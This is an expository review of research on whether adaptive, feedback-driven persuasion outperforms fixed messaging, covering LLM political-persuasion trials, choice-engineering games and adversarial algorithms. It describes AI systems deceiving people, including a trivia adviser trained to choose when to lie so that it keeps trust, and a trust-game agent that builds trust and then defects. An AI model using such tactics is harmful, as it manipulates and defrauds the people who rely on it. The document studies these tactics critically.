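# Persuasion That Adapts to Its Target: How Much Feedback Adds, and What It Implies for Manipulative AI

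## What feedback adds to persuasion, and how to measure it

Persuasion is trying to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A persuader can prepare everything in advance or adjust to how the person responds. Suppose two fraudsters sell shares in the same fake fund. One emails a polished two-page pitch to ten thousand addresses. The other writes to a single person, learns from her first reply that she lost money in the last crash, and starts emphasising safety instead of high returns. When she asks how withdrawals work, the next message explains them.

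The emailed pitch is open-loop persuasion, which is planned in advance and does not change with the person's responses. The second fraudster practises closed-loop persuasion, in which the target's responses determine what the persuader does next. The terms come from control engineering. A closed-loop controller, as *Vocal Interactivity in Crowds, Flocks and Swarms* (2019) describes it, compares the result it senses with its goal and acts to reduce the difference. This lets it correct for disturbances that it never senses directly. Similarly, the fraudster can respond when she goes quiet without knowing why.

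Most people would expect a fraudster who adapts to the target to persuade better than one who doesn't. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, treats it as common knowledge among salespeople that a dialogue, which earns trust and uncovers reservations, persuades better than a brochure. That is probably right, but Rosenberg gives no measurements. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the dialogue's advantage comes from adapting to the listener, since a dialogue is usually longer than a brochure and contains more.

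### Honest and dishonest persuaders

Closed-loop persuasion can be honest, as when a doctor asks what worries a patient about a vaccine and then addresses that worry. A forged prospectus is open-loop, but it is still fraud. We therefore need separate terms to describe whether persuasion is honest.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the process used to influence someone. A rational persuader is open about their goals, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. A manipulator deliberately bypasses the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat deception as the special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes false beliefs.

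Manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without obviously bypassing anyone's reason. Deceptive persuasion is a narrower category and easier to check. It relies on the target holding false beliefs about the facts, the persuader or the persuader's aim. A deceptive persuader can therefore make many true statements, provided the target is mistaken about the purpose of those statements.

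Feedback could both help and hurt a liar. He can tell from the target's replies when suspicion is rising, which an honest persuader has less need to know. But he also has to improvise answers, and any of them might contradict an earlier one.

### The loop and its four timescales

Each pass through the loop has four steps. The persuader observes a response (a reply, a click, a silence), estimates what it implies about the person, chooses the next move to suit the goal, and acts, which produces a new response. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe much the same cycle in social media feeds and chatbots. A feed mostly picks among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write an answer to the objection the user has just made. They hypothesize that this tightens the loop.

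*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) had chatbots debate controversial topics with participants in an experiment with 266 people. The participants' opinions barely moved, and the chatbots drifted towards them. Adapting to someone helps to persuade them only if the persuader keeps the same goal while changing its approach.

Persuaders can adapt to feedback at four speeds. The fastest is within a conversation, where each of the target's replies shapes the persuader's next message. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can hold a conversation, does this by default because it generates each message from the conversation so far. Its parameters, which were set in training, stay fixed during the conversation.

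A slower feedback loop runs across repeated contacts with one person over days or weeks, and it requires notes or stored memory. The obvious criminal case is the romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster spends weeks building trust in an online relationship before steering the victim into a fake investment. Researchers have also begun to study repeated contact with LLMs. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults held four weekly conversations with an LLM on one topic. Repeated contact forms a feedback loop only if something the persuader learns in one conversation changes a later one.

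The third loop runs across many people. A persuader sends several versions of a message, counts the responses and sends the most successful version more often. A bandit algorithm automates this by trying several options and shifting towards those that have worked best so far. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler must split limited coins between testing machines and playing the one that has paid best.

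The slowest feedback loop operates across training runs and changes the persuader itself. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. If the reward is how much the system persuades listeners, training makes whatever persuaded them more frequent, including tactics nobody asked for.

Collecting a human reaction to every candidate reply would be slow, so developers often use a reward model, which is trained to predict a score. Here the score is how much a reply will persuade the listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on past conversations and used it to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates.

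A persuader can use feedback on one timescale but not on another. Suppose a bandit algorithm has picked the best of fifty pitches from the clicks of a hundred thousand people, and the fraudster sends that pitch unchanged to the next person. For her, the pitch is still open-loop, because it doesn't adapt to her responses. Personalization, which means giving the persuader information about the individual such as age, politics or stated reasons, is also open-loop if the persuader has the information beforehand and ignores how the person responds.

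### A formula for the gain

The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who met the persuader and a control group. Write E for that effect. Then:

Gain from feedback = E(adaptive persuader) − E(best non-adaptive persuader)

with content, time and attention the same on both sides.

Measuring the gain against the best fixed plan is a demanding test. A perfectly skilled adaptive persuader could never have a negative gain, because he could always ignore the replies and follow that plan. Real persuaders misread people, so a measured gain can fall below zero. A weak comparison makes almost any adaptation look better than it is. In the 2010 review *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, tailored messages significantly beat no message, or a message on another subject, in all six comparisons, but significantly beat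 a generic message about exercise in only one of six.

Comparing a conversation with a fixed message does not isolate the gain from feedback, because the two also differ in other ways. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the fixed message was 200 words long, while the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The people who talked saw more arguments, spent more time on them, and probably paid closer attention because they had to reply.

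They also had to put their own views into words. Psychologists call this kind of mental work "elaboration", and some theories hold that it changes attitudes by itself. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to separate its effect from that of customization. They assigned people to a generic message, a message tailored to them, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation, and then checked that the core arguments were much the same in all four. This controls for content fairly well, but it doesn't separate the effect of adjusting the message during a conversation from the effect of the target's own effort.

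### The yoked control

Separating those two requires a yoked control, in which a person receives the messages that were adapted to someone else. Psychologists have long used this design in experiments on learning. Here, researchers would pair Ann with Ben at random. Ann would talk to the adaptive persuader, and Ben would receive the messages it wrote for Ann, in the same order and at the same pace. Ben would also type replies, so he would spend about as much time and effort as Ann, but his replies wouldn't affect the next message.

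With invented numbers, a three-arm experiment might come out like this:

| Arm | Full set of arguments | Target writes replies | Replies steer the messages | Effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed message | no | no | no | 6 |
| Conversation adapted to someone else | yes | yes | no | 8 |
| Adapted conversation | yes | yes | yes | 9 |

The adapted conversation beats the fixed message by 3 points. Two of those points appear even when the conversation was meant for someone else, so they come from the extra content, time, attention and effort. Feedback accounts for the remaining point. Someone who compared only the fixed message and the adapted conversation would attribute all 3 points to feedback, three times its actual effect.

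Even that 1 point may overstate what feedback adds. Ben will sometimes get an answer to an objection he never raised, and a conversation full of non sequiturs could well persuade less than a good general script. The yoked control isolates the link between response and message, but it may not be the best non-adaptive persuader, which the formula requires. A careful experiment would include the good script as a fourth arm.

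An experiment on single messages found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages to people's real attributes, tailor them to wrong attributes, or write the best generic message it could. The effects were 4.83 points for accurate tailoring, 3.12 for false tailoring and 6.20 for the generic message. Accurate tailoring was therefore 1.7 points more persuasive than false tailoring and 1.4 points less persuasive than the generic message. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the direction of each is uncertain, but the estimate of what tailoring adds clearly depends on the comparison message.

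*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to switching feedback on and off within a conversation. A chatbot running on the older model GPT-4 Turbo argued against 24 people's opinions while a headset recorded their heart rate and pupil size, and in half of the conversations it received those signals. In those conversations, attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). However, only in those conversations was the chatbot also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions when it had the signals, but that might be due to the instruction just as easily as to the signals. To separate the two, a yoked version of the study would keep the instruction but give the chatbot another person's signals.

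Mathematicians have studied an abstract form of the same comparison, called the adaptivity gap. In *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009) define it as the value of the best adaptive policy divided by the value of the best non-adaptive one. This gap is a ratio, whereas the gain from feedback is a difference. For a class of problems with diminishing returns, where each step adds less the more steps came before it, they prove that the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

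Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, prove a limit of 2 for a broader class, using what is essentially a yoked control. They take the best adaptive plan, simulate the responses at random, and apply the resulting sequence of steps to the real case without looking at the real responses. This sequence achieves at least half of the adaptive plan's expected value.

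These results are not about persuasion, and their limits on the gap probably do not apply to it. Both proofs assume that the outcome of one step reveals nothing about the next, but a person's reply to one argument can reveal a good deal about how she will take another. The assumption of diminishing returns may also fail, because steps can make each other more valuable. For example, a request for money may achieve nothing without weeks of friendly talk before it. Without such assumptions, the gap can be arbitrarily large.

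### Reading the numbers

Most of these effects are in percentage points, often on a scale where people rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A 9-point effect is an average, so it could mean that everybody shifted by 9 points or that a few people shifted much further. Relative gains make the same results sound bigger. In the invented example, the adapted conversation is 3 points, or 50%, more persuasive than the fixed message and 1 point, or 12.5%, more persuasive than the yoked one. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message, a difference of 2.94 points.

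Attitudes are also easier to measure than behaviour, but the two need not change together. This matters for fraud, where the relevant outcome is whether the target pays. A meta-analysis that Carrillo and colleagues cite found AI persuaders about as effective as human ones overall, but weaker at changing what people intend to do than what they think.

Some experiments do record choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured whether people picked a sponsored book. The share who did ranged from 22% to 61% across five conditions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit money after the conversation. Their control group read information cards slanted towards one side, so their effects measure what the conversation added to biased reading. This is a harder test than a comparison with no persuasion.

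All of these comparisons depend on random assignment. People who keep answering a stranger's messages differ from people who delete them. They may be lonelier, more trusting, or already interested in investing. Comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the messages' effects. In a randomized trial, chance determines who meets which persuader, so apart from the persuader the groups differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would produce. Running such a trial with a real romance-baiting scam would be unethical.

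Detecting small gains requires very large trials. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial needs about 1,100 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and about 9,800 for a 1-point difference. Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments with roughly 1,800 people each, designed to detect differences of 2 points or more. These experiments would probably have missed a gain from feedback of the size in the invented example.

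## Fixed and adaptive influence in controlled choice tasks

The effect of feedback is much easier to isolate in a game with two buttons than in a conversation. The cleanest comparison of fixed and adaptive influence in such a game is the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019).

Each player chose between two options 100 times and won one cent whenever the chosen option carried a reward. Players never saw what the other option would have paid. Researchers competed to make players prefer one option, the target, but had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so neither was worth more. A player who ignored the rewards would pick the target half the time on average, so 50% is the natural baseline.

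Researchers could enter two kinds of schedule. A fixed schedule listed in advance which trials carried a reward on each side, and every player got the same list. An adaptive schedule was a program that placed the next trial's rewards based on the player's choices so far. The competition therefore compared fixed (open-loop) with adaptive (closed-loop) influence, using the same game, number of rewards and number of choices for both. The organisers recruited 3,521 people through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person one schedule.

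*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) found that an adaptive algorithm called RaCaS outperformed the best fixed schedule. Players chose the target 70.4% of the time under one version of RaCaS and 69.2% under another that was almost identical, or 69.8% overall. The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions' lead over the best fixed schedule were 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points. The midpoints of those intervals imply that players chose the target about 65% of the time under the best fixed schedule.

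The best fixed schedule moved choices about 15 points from the 50% baseline, and the adaptive one moved them about 20. Adapting to the player added roughly 5 points, or a third of the fixed schedule's effect.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The published test statistics imply that 131 people played against each version of RaCaS and 601 against the best fixed schedule. The groups differ in size because the organisers sent more players to whichever schedules were doing best, a method that is itself a bandit algorithm run across many people.

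A more serious worry is that different people designed the two winners. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) credits the most effective schedule in the organisers' own study to CATIE, a mathematical model of choice that combines several tendencies, such as inertia and following trends. This must mean the most effective fixed schedule, since RaCaS beat every other entry. RaCaS came from intuition, so its designers may have been better at the game. However, they also entered fixed schedules, and *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of them, puts the best of these at roughly 64%, not significantly different from the fixed-track winner. The same team therefore gained about 6 points when it could respond to the player.

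### How the winning algorithm works

RaCaS stands for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Its designers got the idea while trying out their fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people would stay with an option if they thought they could predict its rewards, even if those rewards were no better.

For the first 11 trials, every second click on the target earns a reward. From trial 12 every third click is rewarded, from trial 26 every fourth, and from trial 41 every fifth. The rewards then become more frequent again, with every fourth click rewarded from trial 61 and every third from trial 81. Each pattern lasts long enough for an attentive player to spot it.

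The algorithm adapts when the player does not follow the pattern. If she tries the other option, the sequence stops and resumes only after she has gone back to the target. If she clicks ten times in a row without a reward, the algorithm switches to an easier pattern, so that a player who has lost track can follow it again.

RaCaS must also assign the other option's 25 rewards, and it places them on trials where the target also carries a reward. Suppose a player has worked out that every fourth click on the target is rewarded and has just made three clicks on it without a reward. She is very unlikely to switch now, so she will probably miss a reward on the other option and never know it was there. The algorithm leaves any remaining rewards for the last few trials, when a player who finds one has little time to act on it.

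This makes the other option look worse than it is. A player who tries it now and then usually finds nothing, so she tries it less often, which makes its remaining rewards easier to hide. She soon concludes from experience that the target gives better rewards. Nothing on the screen is false, but the influence works partly through her mistaken belief about the rewards, which brings it close to deceptive persuasion. She couldn't detect this from her own results, but a log of the rewards on both sides would make it obvious.

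Players gained nothing by favoring one option. They collected about 25 rewards on average, which is what random clicking would earn. Among those who faced RaCaS, players who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, while the rest collected 24.6.

A fixed schedule can use some of the same tactics. The RaCaS team's fixed entries clustered the target's rewards early. They held back many of the other option's rewards until the end and placed others just after a reward on the target, on the theory that people rarely switch when they have just won. But a fixed schedule can't adjust to whether a player actually won that reward, or whether she is choosing the target at all.

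That difference may not account for the whole gap of 5 or 6 points, because RaCaS also offered players a pattern to discover, whereas the team's fixed schedules relied on early rewards and concealment. Replaying one player's RaCaS schedule to another, as a yoked control, would help to separate the effects of these two differences, but the competition did not include this control.

We also don't know how close either winner came to the best possible schedule. The rules allow about 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> fixed schedules, and the competition tested a handful. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that several of RaCaS's settings were arbitrary, and they expect that tuning would strengthen it. Further work could therefore widen or close the gap between the two winners.

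### Training a program to exploit human choices

RaCaS began as a hunch about people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a machine can use a three-step method to find effective tactics for the same game without such a hunch.

They began by building a simulated player, which they call the learner model. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it carries an internal state from one trial to the next as a running summary of what has happened. After each trial, the network takes in the player's choice and whether it paid, updates its state, and outputs a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers trained it on 484 people who had played the game without an adversary, by minimising

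L = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

where πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability that the network gave to the choice that person n actually made on trial t. The loss L is small when the network gives high probabilities to what people really did. The network was tiny, with at most ten units in its recurrent layer.

The researchers then froze the simulated player and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, against it. On each trial, the adversary received the simulated player's internal state and the number of rewards already placed. It chose whether to reward the target, the other option, both or neither, and it scored a point whenever the simulated player picked the target. Candidate adversaries trained for up to 900,000 steps, which would have been far too slow with people. The researchers scored them over 2,000 simulated games.

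Finally, the adversary played against real people. The learner model now updated its internal state from each person's choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used that state to place the next rewards. Neither network's weights changed during the game, but the rewards still depended on what the person did. An LLM adapts within a conversation in much the same way.

The 157 people in this test chose the target 70% of the time, almost exactly the RaCaS result. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4% of the time against the same adversary, about 6 points more often. The researchers suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose data they used for training.

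Simulated games revealed some of the adversary's tactics. In one game, it rewarded the target several times in a row at the start, then less often to save some rewards for later. It used up the other option's rewards on trials where the player was likely to choose the target. When the player chose the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In another game, the player tended to alternate. It usually returned to the target after an unrewarded try of the other option, and the adversary placed the other option's rewards on those return trials.

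That last tactic depends on recognising an individual player's habit, so it does use feedback. But Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule in this game, so we can't tell from their 70% alone how much the feedback added. Compared with the competition's 65%, it again suggests a gain of about 5 points. This comparison is weaker evidence than the competition itself, because nobody randomly assigned people between the two studies.

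### The cost of misjudging the learner

An adaptive persuader needs some idea of how people will react, and a wrong idea can cost more than feedback gains. Dan and Loewenstein demonstrated this before the competition with a simulated player called a Q-learner. It keeps an estimate Q of how well each option pays and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. After a choice, it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

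Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the choice was rewarded and 0 if it wasn't, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. With α at 0.2, an estimate of 0.40 rises to 0.52 after a reward and falls to 0.32 after no reward. The estimate for the unchosen option doesn't change, so hidden rewards don't affect it.

Dan and Loewenstein optimised some schedules for the Q-learner and others for CATIE, then tested both sets on the Q-learner. The table shows their simulation results alongside the results from people.

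| Who made the choices | What the schedules were designed for | Target chosen, fixed schedule | Target chosen, adaptive schedule | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated Q-learner | Q-learner | 64% | 70% | 6 |
| Simulated Q-learner | CATIE | 53% | 52% | −1 |
| People, best competition entries | People | about 65% | 69.8% | about 5 |
| People, entries by the RaCaS team | People | about 64% | 69.8% | about 6 |

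Adapting added 6 points when the model of the player was right, but with the wrong model the adaptive schedule barely beat chance. A crude fixed schedule that put all the target option's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last did better than that, reaching 55%.

Dezfouli and colleagues found the same thing when they swapped their adversaries. The adversary trained on human data got a Q-learner to choose the target 55.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the one trained on Q-learners. Against the simulated human, the adversary trained on Q-learners reached 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the one trained on human data. Each mismatch lowered the rate by about 18 percentage points, around three times what adapting seems to add. These were all simulations, so they don't show how badly a mismatched adversary would do against real people.

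A persuader who understands people in general but can't see a particular person's reactions may therefore do better than one who sees every reaction but misreads them. This argument is limited, though, because these adversaries could not change their model of the player during a game. A human fraudster who notices that flattery isn't working can drop his theory of the victim and try another.

Models of human choice are also no longer limited to ten-unit networks trained on a single game. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses language models to predict individual people's decisions in several families of task, including bandit games and social ones. Such a model might let someone build an adversary without first collecting hundreds of plays of the same game. But better prediction does not guarantee better steering, because an adversary pushes people into situations that rarely arise in ordinary play,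 and a model trained on ordinary play may be wrong about them. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly for this reason.

### A plan without feedback, and a game of trust

In the second game that Dezfouli and colleagues studied, the adversary received no feedback on how the player was responding. Players saw 350 symbols in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, not how many of each appeared. Its inputs were the trial number and how many of each symbol it had already used.

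The researchers trained the simulated player on 770 people who saw the symbols in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Those 139 made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw a random order. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. It did not bunch them together, which would probably have put players on their guard.

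So general data about how people behave was enough to make this group do measurably worse, without information about any individual. The researchers didn't build an adaptive version, so we don't know whether it would have lowered performance further.

The third game is closer to fraud. In each of ten rounds, the human player, called the investor, receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee gets 30. The investor gains 5 units if the trustee returns half of that and loses 2.5 if the trustee returns a quarter.

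Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that made random repayments. On the whole, people invested more after a generous repayment. To make money over repeated rounds, a trustee therefore has to give some back to build trust, because keeping everything pays well only once.

The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and tested it on 209 people. It began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It also adjusted its repayments to the person's behavior, returning up to 75% when someone invested very little early on, to draw out larger investments. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. Romance-baiting scams follow a similar sequence, first showing victims fake profits.

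The same method could also serve a cooperative goal. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' final earnings as equal as possible, left a smaller gap between them than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking one.

The profit-seeking adversary earned more than random repayment, but random repayment is a weak baseline. A fixed plan, such as repaying generously for a few rounds and then stopping, might earn most of the same money, and the experiment had no trustee that followed such a plan. As in the symbol game, the adversary worked, but we don't know how much its responsiveness contributed.

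### An adviser that chooses when to lie

In all of these games, the adversary controlled rewards or the order of events and never had to say anything false. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI adviser that gave false answers. In the lab, 75 university students played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and then divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. If all three players gave 40% of their points to the AI and it was wrong, the team could earn at most 60% of the maximum.

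For ten rounds, the AI was honest and right 75% of the time. In each of the next 15, it chose whether to give a correct or a wrong answer, aiming to lower the team's score. When it lied, it sided with the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that player was wrong in that round. The players didn't know the AI was working against them.

Lying costs the adviser trust, so it has to choose its moments. One version of the attacker used a simple formula for this. It treats a player's trust in the AI as a random quantity with an average of

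(1 + w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub>) / (2 + w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>f</sub>n<sub>f</sub>)

where n<sub>s</sub> and n<sub>f</sub> are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the player has seen, and the weights w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>f</sub> are how strongly she reacts to each. For illustration, set both weights to 1. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust averages 9/12, or 0.75. One lie lowers it to 0.69, and it takes three correct answers to get back to 0.75. The attacker searched through possible sequences of truths and lies for the one that would do the most harm overall.

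A second version replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on earlier players' behaviour. It significantly lowered team scores (p < 0.01, 13 teams), while the formula version had no clear effect (p = 0.12, 12 teams). The difference between the two was significant (p < 0.05). This fits the idea that knowing how people react matters a great deal. However, the two versions also had somewhat different goals, and the formula version included an extra penalty that depended on its ratio of right to wrong answers, so the better model may not explain the whole difference.

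The comparison with the first ten rounds also doesn't show how much feedback mattered. No team kept an honest adviser for all 25 rounds, and none had an adviser that lied on a schedule fixed in advance. An AI that gave wrong answers more often, without timing them carefully, would presumably have hurt the teams too, and we can't tell how much the timing added to the harm.

The experiment is most informative about how lying weakens an adviser's influence. Teams facing the neural-network attacker gave fewer and fewer points to the AI's answers as the rounds went on. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only after it has done its damage. Drawing on earlier research about people working with AI, *Position* (2025) likewise warns that even small visible drops in accuracy quickly erode trust. Both conclusions depend on people finding out that the advice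 was wrong. The trivia game revealed the correct answer after every round, whereas a false claim about an investment might go undiscovered for months.

### How far these results carry over to persuasion

The stakes in these games were trivial. People in the competition received 40 cents for taking part plus a cent per reward. A typical bonus was 25 cents, and sticking with the pattern cost about 3 cents. Someone deciding about her savings has much more reason to check the alternative, but real decisions rarely offer a hundred quick chances to do so.

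Players also had no opinion about the two buttons before they started. Shifting someone between options she doesn't care about is probably far easier than changing a view she already holds. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The interventions are very different, but such a large ratio is a good reason not to expect 20-point shifts outside a game like this.

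Feedback could be more or less valuable in conversation than it is here. A player's click shows only which of two buttons she preferred, while in conversation she can explain exactly what is holding her back. But the algorithm gets 100 clicks, while the persuader had about seven turns in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

The rule of 25 rewards per side also matters, and it has no exact counterpart in persuasion. Dan and Loewenstein point out that without such a rule, the best plan is obviously to put every available reward on the target and none on the other option, which requires no feedback. In the competition, responding to the player was valuable largely because the algorithm also had to put rewards on the other option and keep her from finding them, which required a good guess about her next choice.

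A liar can promise the other side any amount of good news, but he is limited by his credibility, which he loses whenever he is caught. Of the experiments here, only the trivia study required the adversary to manage its credibility. That study had no comparison liar who followed a fixed schedule, so it can't show how much the feedback helped.

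## Conversation compared with a fixed message

Feedback might add more in a conversation than in a two-button game. The largest relevant experiment, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared talking to an LLM with reading a short message from the same LLM.

Three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, according to the accepted manuscript. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. Most then talked to one of 19 LLMs, which was instructed to persuade them using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. They had to complete two exchanges to be paid and could continue for up to ten. Afterwards, they rated the same stance again. The experiments covered 707 stances, so the results are unlikely to depend on a few unusual topics.

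In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved attitudes by 6.1 points relative to the control group, and conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The researchers report these gains as 41% and 52%. The 41% doesn't match the other figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but this doesn't affect the gains in points, which come from comparing the conversation and message groups directly and are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for both models).

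A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% of the original effect in one set of conversations and 42% in another. These figures measure how much of a conversation's effect lasts, and its advantage over a fixed message may last to a different degree.

### What the conversations had that the messages lacked

The conversations had room for far more information than a 200-word message, and information seems to matter a great deal. The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence. It moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

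At that rate, a gain of 2.94 points would take about ten extra claims, but the average conversation across all models and strategies contained only 5.6. Extra claims may therefore not account for the whole gap, and time, effort and adaptation could all have contributed to the rest. This estimate is rough, because GPT-4o may have made more claims than average, and a rate that describes differences between strategies may not apply to the difference between a conversation and a message.

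The results for individual strategies, though, give little evidence that adaptation helps. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the person's views and listens before arguing. This strategy probably depends on the person's answers more than any other, yet it did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Another prompt, which described several strategies and let the model choose among them during the conversation, did at least 0.9 points worse than the plain instruction to give information. Telling the model about the person beforehand added less than half a point on average.

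These results suggest that telling a model to supply facts changes political attitudes more than encouraging it to listen or vary its tactics. They don't show that feedback was useless, because the model saw every reply under all eight strategies.

### Matching the arguments

If extra content explains most of the gap, most of conversation's advantage should disappear when the fixed message contains the same arguments. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues fit this prediction. They used much the same core arguments in every condition, and all four approaches changed attitudes, but neither tailoring the message nor discussing it with the AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message. The trials were large enough that they would probably have detected a 3-point gain from conversation itself.

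Hackenburg and colleagues describe their result as a sharp contrast with this work and note that their study was larger. The difference in size may partly explain the contrast. But their chatbots were also free to use arguments that were not in the 200-word message, which could produce the same contrast even if both studies were perfectly precise.

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, matched the content more strictly. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, and paired each with a fact (for example, recycling a ton of paper saves about 17 trees). Each of their 43 participants received one set of five as an essay, a chat or a text-based story game. After every message from the chatbot or the game, a program checked which facts had come up and reminded the model of the rest. Participants could finish only when all five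 had appeared.

Of those who talked to the chatbot, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay and 14% of those who played the game. The chatbot's lead over the essay was statistically significant (p = 0.012), so conversation may add something even when the facts are the same. But the chatbot didn't seem to make people more willing to act than the essay did. In both groups, 29% reported a stronger intention to act.

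The game is a useful comparison because it was also interactive. It responded to what players typed, lasted longer than the chat (13 minutes on average against just under 10) and contained more than three times as much text. Yet players rated its arguments as less convincing than the essay's. They mostly picked actions from a menu and typed about 3 words per turn, while people in the chat typed about 22. This fits the theory that people partly persuade themselves by putting their views into words. A simpler explanation is that players may have disliked the story, which several of them called unrealistic.

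This study is suggestive at best, because it had about 14 people per group. Most participants were young and came from around one university, and they judged for themselves whether their attitudes had changed. The study also did not equalise the time and effort that people spent.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no advantage for conversation. They asked 200 people, in Hebrew, five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. A quarter then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on Telegram, and another quarter read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each question. The other half talked to a person or read a person's paragraphs. When asked again, people changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the chatbot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. The figures were 23.6% after talking to a person and 21.2% after reading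 a person's paragraphs. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The near-tie between chat and text is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group gave 250 answers, so the margin of error on the 0.8-point difference would be about 7 points in either direction even if every answer were independent. The measure also counts any change of answer, including a move away from the partner's view. No group answered twice with nothing in between, so we don't know how many answers would have changed anyway.

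The chatbot's design may also have limited its effect. A second model condensed each message and rewrote it to match the participant's style, which adapted the message to the participant but probably removed some of its content. The chatbot also had to cover five topics in one conversation.

None of these experiments had a yoked control, so they can't separate the benefit of typing replies from the benefit of having those replies shape the next message.

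### AI against expert persuaders

Human persuaders also adapt, and the best have years of practice at reading people. If conversation is persuasive because the speaker can adapt, they should be hard to outperform.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. AI's persuasiveness relative to humans also did not differ significantly between conversations and single messages, but seven studies could have revealed only a large effect. Because the analysis compares AI with humans in each format, it doesn't show which format persuades better.

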